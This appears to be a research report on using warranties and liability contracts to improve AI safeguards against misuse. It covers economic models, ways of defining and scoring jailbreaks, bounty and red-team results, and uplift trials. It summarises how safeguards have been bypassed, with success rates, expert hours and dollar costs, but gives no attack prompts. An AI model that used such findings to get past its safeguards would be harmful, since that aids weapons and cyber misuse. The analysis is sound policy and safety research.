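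If the buyer can check how many spares the seller keeps, a reliable seller can show that its engine is reliable under either contract, and it keeps the right number of spares. If the buyer cannot check, neither contract leads to the right number. Under the repair contract, the seller keeps no spares because it pays nothing when the engine is out of service, and the buyer may not find out whether the engine is reliable. Under the penalty contract, a reliable seller shows that its engine is reliable by accepting a penalty larger than the buyer's real loss, and then keeps more spares than it should to avoid paying that penalty. In the paper's airline example, an engine that is out of service with no spare available costs the buyer $2 million a month, and a spare costs $70,000 a month. The ideal stock of spares would fall short 3.5% of the time, but a seller facing a penalty of $4 million a month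 would keep enough spares to fall short only 1.75% of the time.

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to spare engines is its capacity to respond: staff who monitor use, tools for banning accounts, and patches ready to ship. A warranty that charged the developer for every day a jailbreak stayed open might lead it to overspend on fast repairs, while one that covered only the cost of the repair would give it no reason to hurry. The model takes reliability as given, so it cannot predict whether either contract would lead to a more robust product. Bakshi and colleagues also note that contracts rarely penalise sellers for the number of failures, because sellers can argue that random failures are beyond their control. AI developers could make much the same argument about jailbreaks.

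### What a warranty tells the buyer

A warranty could also improve safeguards indirectly, by helping careful developers win customers. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, so sellers have little reason to make them. Economists call this the lemons problem. A warranty may help buyers tell the products apart, because the same promise costs more to a seller whose product fails more often. This idea grew out of Michael Spence's work on signalling in the 1970s.

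Suppose one developer's safeguards have a 1% chance of failing and another's have a 10% chance, and customers will pay $3 million more in total for a model with a warranty. A $50 million warranty would cost the first developer $500,000 in expected payments and the second $5 million, so only the first would offer it. A $20 million warranty would cost the second developer only $2 million, so both would offer it. In this example, customers can use the warranty to identify the safer developer only if it exceeds $30 million.

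In Spence's model, buyers need to know how warranties correlate with quality across many competing sellers. Frontier AI has few sellers and a short history, so *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) may fit it better. It models a single seller that buyers have never dealt with. If a box could hold up to 100 apples and the seller says only that it contains at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Similarly, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is hiding poor quality, so the seller offers a full one.

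A developer's refusal to warrant its safeguards would not necessarily mean that they were poor. Grossman's model implies that it would, but the model assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, that everyone can see afterwards whether it failed, and that the buyer cannot cause the failure. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI safeguards.

A developer may not know whether its model has an undiscovered universal jailbreak. Wehrt distinguishes manufacturing flaws, which affect some of the items sold, from construction flaws, which affect all of them. The literature focuses on manufacturing flaws because a seller that knew of a construction flaw would not offer a warranty. A universal jailbreak is a construction flaw, since it works on every copy of the model. A warranty against one could at best show how confident the developer was, and a developer that had tested less might be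 more confident.

Customers also have to notice the warranty and care about the failure it covers. *A Reexamination of the "Lemons" Market* (Crocker, 1986) cites evidence that consumers rarely read and compare warranties before buying. Large companies' lawyers presumably do read them, but a bank that buys access to a chatbot loses little if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen, so it has no obvious reason to pay more for a warranty against that.

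Warranties should be a better signal of quality where the buyer suffers the loss, as with security software. *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) models a vendor that promises to cover a share of the customer's loss from a successful attack. The size of the loss is fixed, and investing in security makes an attack less likely, with diminishing returns. Customers are identical, cannot see how much the vendor has invested, and all buy whichever product looks best. Without a warranty, the vendor in the model invests nothing in security. Woods and Simpson acknowledge that real vendors do invest, so the model must leave out other motives.

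One of their numerical examples has a loss of 500 units and a 90% chance of a successful attack on an unprotected customer. Their formula then gives these results:

| Share of loss covered | Vendor's investment | Chance of successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 14% |
| 50% | 14.7 | 6.3% |
| 100% | 21.3 | 4.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first tenth of the coverage, because the loss is so large compared with the cost of preventing it. A promise to cover less than about 0.25% of the loss would still produce no investment. If the chance of failure in the earlier $1 billion example fell along a similar curve, with the same starting point and $5 million threshold, the developer would spend $13.1 million and still have a 1.4% chance of failure. That is more than twice the earlier spending for a much worse result, so the shape of the curve matters as much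 as the size of the payment.

Woods and Simpson also show that customers can use a vendor's prices to estimate how much it expects them to lose. A vendor that charges $10,000 and promises to cover half of any loss must expect the customer's losses to average no more than $20,000, or it would lose money. If it would raise the coverage from 50% to 60% for another $1,000, the vendor expects an average loss of about $10,000. An AI developer's customers could ask for quotes at two coverage levels and learn something about its safeguards without seeing confidential details.

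The estimates would be rough. The calculation works only if the vendor does not charge extra for bearing risk, and real contracts cover listed events rather than a share of all losses. Many customers might claim at once, and a vendor becomes more likely to go bankrupt as it promises to pay more.

### Care on both sides

A developer's business customers can often make a safeguard more likely to fail. They decide who may use their product, how carefully to protect their access keys, and whether to watch for abuse. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, model a product whose performance depends on both the buyer and the seller, each of whom decides separately how much care to take. They use the model to explain why warranties usually cover only part of a loss.

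In Wehrt's algebra, if a failure costs the customer L and the developer pays w of that, preventing the failure saves the developer w and the customer L − w. The developer therefore takes the right amount of care only if w equals L, and the customer only if w is zero. Suppose L is $10 million and a $100,000 precaution would cut the chance of failure by 1.5 percentage points. The precaution is worth taking because it would save $150,000 in expected losses. But if the warranty covers half the loss, whichever side could take the precaution would save only $75,000, so neither would take it.

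A contract can sometimes avoid this by dividing responsibility for failures between the developer and the customer. The developer might pay in full when its classifier misses a harmful request, and nothing when the customer leaks its access keys. Many manufacturers end coverage if the customer opens the product, and a developer could end it if the customer retrains the model or switches off a filter. Such a division works less well when safety depends on both sides at once, just as a car engine needs both good manufacturing and sensible driving.

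According to Wehrt, John Kambhu showed in 1982 that no legal rule gives both buyer and seller the right incentives if the buyer receives exactly what the seller pays. A contract could avoid this problem by sending part of the money to someone else. If the developer paid the full $10 million and half went to a public fund, the developer would have a full incentive to be careful and the customer would have a partial one. But both would also have a reason to settle privately and keep the fund's share.

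Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, use the same conflict to explain why coverage usually shrinks over time and ends long before the product wears out. The argument seems weaker for an AI model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can keep improving the safeguards and watching how customers use the model throughout the contract.

### Who could collect

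The problem is worse if a customer can profit from a failure. Suppose a developer promises $10 million to any customer who demonstrates a universal jailbreak, and finding one costs $100,000. A skilled customer could make $9.9 million by attacking the model, so the warranty would encourage the attacks it was meant to insure against. Preventing this would require a payment smaller than the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI's tests suggest this cost can be tens of thousands of dollars or less, but in the first model above, a payment had to exceed $5 million to have any effect.

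The rewards some developers pay for reporting jailbreaks only have to exceed the searcher's costs, while a warranty has to be large enough to worry the developer. One contract could do both by paying perhaps $150,000 to the finder and $9.85 million to a fund the finder does not control.

Alternatively, the developer could pay only for losses that the customer proves. This removes most of the profit from causing a failure deliberately, although a dishonest customer might still invent or exaggerate a loss. It also leaves out most victims of misuse, who have no contract with the developer, even though the criminal may have one.

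Even a customer with a good claim may not make it. Golding points out in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, written at the US Federal Trade Commission, that earlier signalling models assume every buyer seeks compensation. If only one failure in ten leads to a payment, a $50 million warranty gives the developer the same incentive as a $5 million warranty that always pays, which is too little to induce any effort in the first model above. Multiplying the payment by ten would restore the incentive, if the developer could afford it. The share of failures that lead to a payment could well be lower for misuse, because many victims would not know that AI was involved.

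### Whether the cost simply moves

Developers could also face liability without changing what they build, if they recover the cost from their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this by modeling the AI industry. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much to add to the provider's safety work, and finally how much to sell.

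Each firm's cost per sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety training data that the provider collects and k is the amount that the firm adds. The exponent ρ is less than one because the provider's data is less relevant to the firm's task, and β describes how quickly extra data reduces accidents. The firm pays a however safe the model becomes, but more data reduces the second term. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents.

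Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer accidents help each firm take business from the others. The provider may invest too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the value its investment creates. When the provider does more, the firms may do less, but total safety does not fall.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable. If the law only shifts some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety stays the same and the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. In Woods and Simpson's model, by contrast, moving the loss from the customer to the vendor makes the vendor invest. The two models differ in what customers can see. Tsoy's firms know how much the provider has invested before they bargain, so the provider can already charge more for a safer model. Woods and Simpson's customers cannot see the investment,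 so the vendor gains nothing from investing until it has to bear the loss.

Business customers can probably judge the quality of AI safeguards only in part, because developers keep many details confidential but outside testers can measure some of the results. If those tests improve, a warranty covering losses that business customers already bear should make less difference to safety.

Most harm from misuse falls on outsiders, so making the provider pay for it would often create new liability. In Tsoy's model, liability for accidents that investment can prevent encourages firms to invest in safety, but liability for accidents that nobody can prevent makes every sale less profitable, so firms sell less and have less reason to invest in safety.

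Whether new liability increases or reduces investment depends on the product of two numbers, both measured as a share of the highest price any customer would pay. One is the margin left after unavoidable costs, and the other is the avoidable cost of accidents. If they start at 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.010. Liability that is mostly avoidable might change them to 0.45 and 0.04, which raises the product to 0.018 and increases investment. Liability that is mostly unavoidable might change them to 0.3 and 0.025, which lowers the product to 0.0075 and reduces investment.

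Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and attackers who change their methods when safeguards improve. Tsoy also assumes that investing in safety never makes an AI model less useful, so over-blocking cannot occur. Within those limits, the analysis suggests that whether liability helps or hurts could depend on how failure is defined. A warranty against every jailbreak would add mostly unavoidable costs, while one against universal jailbreaks would add more avoidable ones, because effort does seem to make universal jailbreaks harder to find.

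## What adversarial tests show about defining a jailbreak

A developer that promised to compensate customers for universal jailbreaks would have to agree with them on what counts as one. Economists call an event contractible if a court or an arbitrator could decide whether it happened. People who test AI models by attacking them also need a definition of success before they can report a result or collect a prize. They use four main kinds of definition, and a contract could use any of them to determine when the developer must pay.

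| Definition | Possible clause | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden answer | The developer pays whenever its model gives an answer of a prohibited kind | An expert in the subject |
| Success rate | The developer pays if more than 2% of the attacks in a fixed test succeed | The organisation that runs the test, probably with an automated grader |
| Universal jailbreak | The developer pays if one technique gets detailed answers to ten listed questions | Graders with a marking guide |
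| Severity score | The developer pays more for a jailbreak with a higher score | A panel that applies the scale |

### One forbidden answer

A clause that covers single answers needs a list of what the model must not do. Anthropic has published one for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse in cyberattacks. It sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block all "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system. For now they also block "high-risk dual use", such as writing code to exploit a vulnerability, which security professionals do every day with their clients' permission. Anthropic would like to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests but blocks a large share of them as a precaution. The classifiers are not meant to block benign requests, but sometimes do.

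Lawyers would have much to dispute in this list. Finding a software vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and as low-risk otherwise. The same answer might therefore breach a warranty in June but not in September, after a rival had released a better model. Anthropic also expects to revise the categories. Unless the contract included a fixed copy of the list, the developer could avoid claims without making anyone safer, by moving an activity into a lower-risk category.

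*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that policies based only on a user's intent, or on whether an activity is offensive, lead to inconsistent decisions. It proposes more general criteria for judging each request: how much it would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. An arbitrator could apply these criteria, but two experts could agree on all five and still disagree about whether the benefit to defenders outweighs the risk.

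The verdict also depends on whether the judge looks at the request or the answer, because a malicious request can produce useless code and an innocent-looking one can produce a working weapon. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend scoring the request and the answer separately, agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, and asking cyber experts whether the model's output is dangerous.

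Expert review would be expensive if every forbidden answer could lead to a claim. In one exercise, the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. If each led to a $1,000 payment and an hour of expert review, the payments would total $62 million and the reviews would take one person, working full time, about 30 years.

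### A success rate on a fixed test

A success rate is much easier to judge. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test and 6.2% on the biological one, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test. Other tests show wider gaps between models. Oathout and colleagues tried 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse and got a violation from the leading open-weight model 44% of the time. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model and below 1% for the best two.

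If a contract set the limit at 2%, an arbitrator would need only the test result. The parties could still argue about which version of the model to test, whether the automated grader had made mistakes, and whether the developer had been unlucky. If the test has 1,000 attacks and the model's true rate is 1.4%, the model would exceed the 2% limit by chance in about one run out of twenty. The parties could reduce this problem by using a larger test or repeating any test that the model narrowly failed.

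A more serious problem is that the developer could train its model on the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, but then a developer that fails cannot check whether the items were fair. The items are also hard to keep private, because the prompts normally have to pass through the developer's computers. The parties would probably need a neutral organisation to hold the test and regularly replace the items.

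A developer could also pass by refusing almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that accounts for this by measuring both how well models refuse harmful requests and how well they answer harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common attacks. A warranty could similarly have two limits, perhaps 2% for successful attacks and 1% for refusals of harmless requests. This would be an easy way to include the charge for over-blocking recommended in the economic models, because nobody would have to count wrongful refusals among real users.

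### What a clean test proves

If a model resists every attack in a test, its true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose testers try n independent attacks and the model has the same chance p of failing each time. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

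If n trials produce no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 clean trials and about 0.03% after 10,000.

That conclusion covers only attacks like the ones they tried, and a model can respond very differently to others. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they used one simple attack on its safeguards, it complied up to 99.4% of the time. The model would have looked very safe in a warranty test made up of direct requests, and making the test ten times as long would only have made that result more precise.

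Attackers who adapt drop what fails and repeat what works, so their chance of success depends on the best attack they can find, whereas a test measures an average over attacks that somebody has already thought of. A patch is also limited to known attacks. After Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Although this is good evidence that the safeguards now stop that technique, it is weak evidence that they would stop a new one.

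The 3/n rule can mislead for two further reasons. Test prompts may be less varied than they look. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 20 attacks, and the model treats all versions of an attack alike, then n is effectively 20 and the failure rate could be as high as 14%. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may ban the account first, but a failure rate that looks small in a contract may still be too high to stop a persistent criminal.

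Counting attackers would be better than counting prompts. Suppose 60 skilled teams each spend 40 hours attacking a model, with a good reward for success, and all of them fail. The rule then implies that at most about 5% of similar teams would succeed in 40 hours. This figure accounts for adaptation, since the teams were free to adapt, but it does not apply to teams with 400 hours or next year's tools. Even a 5% limit is not very reassuring, because if 1,000 such teams exist, as many as 50 might succeed, and one of them could publish the method for everyone else.

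### One technique and a list of questions

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute, expects a universal jailbreak to keep producing accurate, harmful information through every exchange a harmful project would need. The institute looks for jailbreaks whose answers are almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

To turn this idea into an event a contract can specify, testers can write, say, ten questions that cover the stages of a dangerous project. They ask a model without safeguards these questions and use its answers to write a marking guide. An attacker succeeds if a single technique gets sufficiently detailed answers to all ten from the safeguarded model.

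The parties could still disagree about what "one technique" means if an attacker has to reword part of the prompt for each question. They would also have to decide whether eight answers out of ten are enough, and how much detail each answer needs. A developer that knew the questions could train a classifier to recognise those ten and little else. The list would therefore have to be secret, or an arbitrator could draw it at random from a much larger set after the attacker submitted the technique.

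Jailbreak bounties already work roughly this way. They are small contracts in which a developer offers a prize to anyone who can make its safeguards fail in a specified way. For the bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 and gave participants ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten. By the 3/n rule, up to 1.6% of similar participants might have succeeded.

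The safeguards that survived this bounty refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic had met the wording partly by over-blocking. It then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack that version through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. The two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a warranty should cover only the version that customers use.

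OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 was also precise. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions from a fresh conversation, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several jailbreaks. This precision makes a claim easier to judge but leaves out failures that matter. A technique that unlocked nine of the ten questions could be just as useful to a terrorist, but would earn at most a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

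The size of a prize is a poor guide to how much harm a failure could cause. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings in its general security bounty (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), almost seven times the top prize in the GPT-5 jailbreak bounty. Gray Swan's contest has $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from several leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic pays nothing for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, though anyone may submit one and tell other affected developers about it. AI Frontiers would like a similar channel for chemical and biological jailbreaks.

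An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear, because skilled people may have better-paid work or may prefer to keep the jailbreaks they find to themselves. Bounties also leave the judging to the developer, which typically writes the questions, grades the answers and decides who gets partial credit. Participants may accept this for a $25,000 prize, but a customer with a $50 million warranty would want someone other than the developer to judge whether the safeguard had failed.

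### How long a jailbreak takes

By the time it published its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A developer could therefore sensibly promise only that finding one would take at least a stated amount of expert time.

The institute measured the 40-fold difference between two models on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

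These times vary widely by subject and type of model. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team more recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This may mean that cyber safeguards are catching up with biological ones, although getting hacking tips could be easier than finding a jailbreak that covers a whole attack.

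The institute found that differences in model capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and resources that companies put into them. If that is right, a warranty on how much expert time a jailbreak takes would hold developers liable for something they can control, and in Tsoy's model that kind of liability increases investment.

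Expert time is still awkward to write into a contract. One team might take two hours and another twenty, so the parties would need to hire several teams and use the median. They would have to decide whether to count the months an expert had spent learning to attack similar models. They would also need a rule for techniques that become public, since publication can turn seven hours of work into ten minutes. A developer could lengthen the measured time by limiting how many requests each account may make, but this would slow a criminal with one account much more than a criminal with hundreds.

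Warranting a minimum dollar cost for a jailbreak would avoid some of these problems, because that cost can include automated attacks and extra accounts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be jailbroken for less than $300. A warranty that a jailbreak would cost at least $10,000 would have separated them from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the tests. The parties would need to revise the figure often, because better AI tools may make attacks cheaper even if the safeguards stay the same.

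### Anthropic's severity scale

None of these definitions distinguishes well between a jailbreak that helps an expert attack a hospital and one that helps a student write a clumsy virus. Anthropic has tried to do this with a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It published the draft when it made Fable 5 available again after a government-ordered suspension, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 4 July. The scale has four axes:

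| Axis | What raises the score | What gives a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | It takes attackers no further than their existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or types of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker who knows the technique needs little effort or skill with AI to use it | Not specified in the main description |
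| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five severity levels: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

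Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If a contract set that ratio at five and the payment for CJS-4 at $10 million, the developer would owe $2 million for CJS-3, $400,000 for CJS-2 and $80,000 for CJS-1. A disagreement over a single level could be worth $8 million, so both sides would spend heavily on experts.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. In a contract, the ban on lowering the level would protect customers from a developer that accepted the scores and then argued that the result was too harsh. The power to raise it would be harder to use, because Anthropic's list of reasons is open-ended and a developer would not want to owe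 an extra $8 million at somebody's discretion. The parties would probably delete this power or limit it to named cases.

Tying money to discoverability would create odd incentives, because a technique scores zero on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum once it is public. The developer could save money by persuading the reporter to stay quiet, and a customer could increase its claim by publishing the technique. A contract could avoid rewarding publication by leaving this axis out or by fixing the score on the day of the report.

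The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the four axes a reasonable start but warns that CVSS worked badly when organisations used it alone to decide what to fix. A score does not reflect whether criminals are exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. The same jailbreak would get the same score on Anthropic's axes whether it worked on a customer service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers, though the likely losses are very different. A warranty with one business customer could allow for this by setting higher payments for agents with more access.

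Resilient Cyber also objects to developers controlling the scale that rates their own products, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit, control it. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system in November, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. An industry group is less likely than a single company to favour one developer, but its members would share an interest in low scores if scores determined payments.

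Capability gain would probably cause the most trouble in a contract. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and if a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Essentially the same behaviour from a jailbroken model today would make the jailbreak CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

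This makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix first. But under a warranty, a developer could owe less each month without improving its safeguards, because other tools had improved. It could delay a claim until a rival caught up, unless the contract based the comparison on the day the jailbreak was first used. It might also argue that a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. If an attacker could break Grok 4.5 for less than $300, every other developer could use Grok's abilities as the baseline, and the weakest safeguards in the industry would reduce what everyone owed. A developer could even use an older, poorly guarded model of its own as the baseline.

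A contract could list the tools that count as the baseline and exclude jailbroken models from it. The parties would still have to measure how much further an attacker could get with the jailbroken model than with those tools.

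## What trials and simulations show about measuring misuse uplift

A contract could ignore bypasses and pay only when a model gives someone uplift. The developer would then owe nothing for jailbreaks that help nobody, which is also the purpose of the capability-gain axis in Anthropic's severity scale. But uplift is the difference between what a person did with the model and what they would have done without it, and nobody can observe both. If someone makes a toxin with a chatbot's help, nobody can know for certain whether they would have succeeded with only a search engine.

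Researchers get around this by randomly dividing similar people into two groups, giving one group a model, and comparing how many succeed in each. If the groups are large enough, differences between individuals mostly cancel out, so the difference in success rates estimates the model's average effect. The researchers still can't tell which of the people who succeeded with the model needed it.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

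*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools for 76 of them and gave the other 77 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

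The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling two loops of DNA, and producing particles of a harmless virus. Five people with only the internet did so (6.6%), and four with AI (5.2%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

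The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, which also included using a pipette and measuring RNA. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

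The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also tested the models without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could do, not what safeguards would have let through. Testing a safeguard would take a third group using the model as customers get it.

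The models are also old by now. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials for the DNA task, 27 used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method. Twelve of the remaining 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

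### Other trials, other numbers

Computer-based tests show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The UK AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Answering questions or writing a protocol is easier than carrying one out, so a contract would have to specify which tasks it covers, as well as which users. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study often did better alone than the novices using them, which suggests that more practised users would have gained more.

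For cyberattacks, the institute commissioned a trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Safeguards slowed people down, as half of the AI users ran into refusals and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up prompts.

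These results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the person instructing it needed no real knowledge of hacking. Anyone basing a warranty on the first trial would have assumed that novices couldn't carry out the harder attacks even with AI, which stopped being true about three months after the trial ended.

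Faster trials would help but are hard to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, says the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year as a check on quicker tests.

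The comparison group can matter as much as the date. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial of biological planning that compared the company's model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, instead of with the internet alone. If both models doubled a novice's chance of success, such a trial would show no uplift.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

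Nobody can rerun an eight-week trial each time someone finds a jailbreak, but a developer can keep updating the calculation in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one deals with a lone novice with less than $30,000 to spend.

Experts write a set of requests that someone pursuing the harm would need to make. Red teamers then try to get the safeguarded model to answer these requests, in any order they like. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. Each red teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

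Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer measures their effect separately. A red teamer who would have been banned keeps working, but the developer adds a penalty to their time. To set the penalty, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team cannot use. If replacing an account takes five days and an attacker would lose six accounts, bans add 30 days.

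The developer combines the curves to estimate how long evasion takes, then works out how many attackers would persist that long. Suppose a project takes 200 days with the internet alone and 60 with an unguarded model, and the safeguards add 90 days, including the 30 for bans. Attackers make 20 attempts a year, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage. Attackers give up after 50 days on average, and the share who last t days is exp(−t/50).

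| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who last | Expected damage per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 200 | 1.8% | $3.7 million | None |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 30% | $60 million | $57 million |
| Safeguarded model | 150 | 5.0% | $10 million | $6.3 million |
| Safeguarded model, bans have no effect | 120 | 9.1% | $18 million | $14 million |

In this invented example, the safeguards remove almost nine tenths of the uplift, and bans account for much of that reduction. Real safeguards may cause much less delay, since experts at the UK AI Security Institute have broken safeguards against biological misuse within hours. If the safeguards added only ten days, the uplift would be about $46 million.

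The result also depends on things a red team cannot measure. If attackers persisted for an average of 100 days instead of 50, the uplift from the same safeguarded model would rise from $6.3 million to almost $18 million.

In the simulation, the developer has three months to respond to a universal jailbreak. The risk rises gradually because the jailbreak only lets people already working on an attack progress as fast as they would with an unguarded model. Clymer and colleagues assume that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. If news of it attracted more attackers, the developer would have less time.

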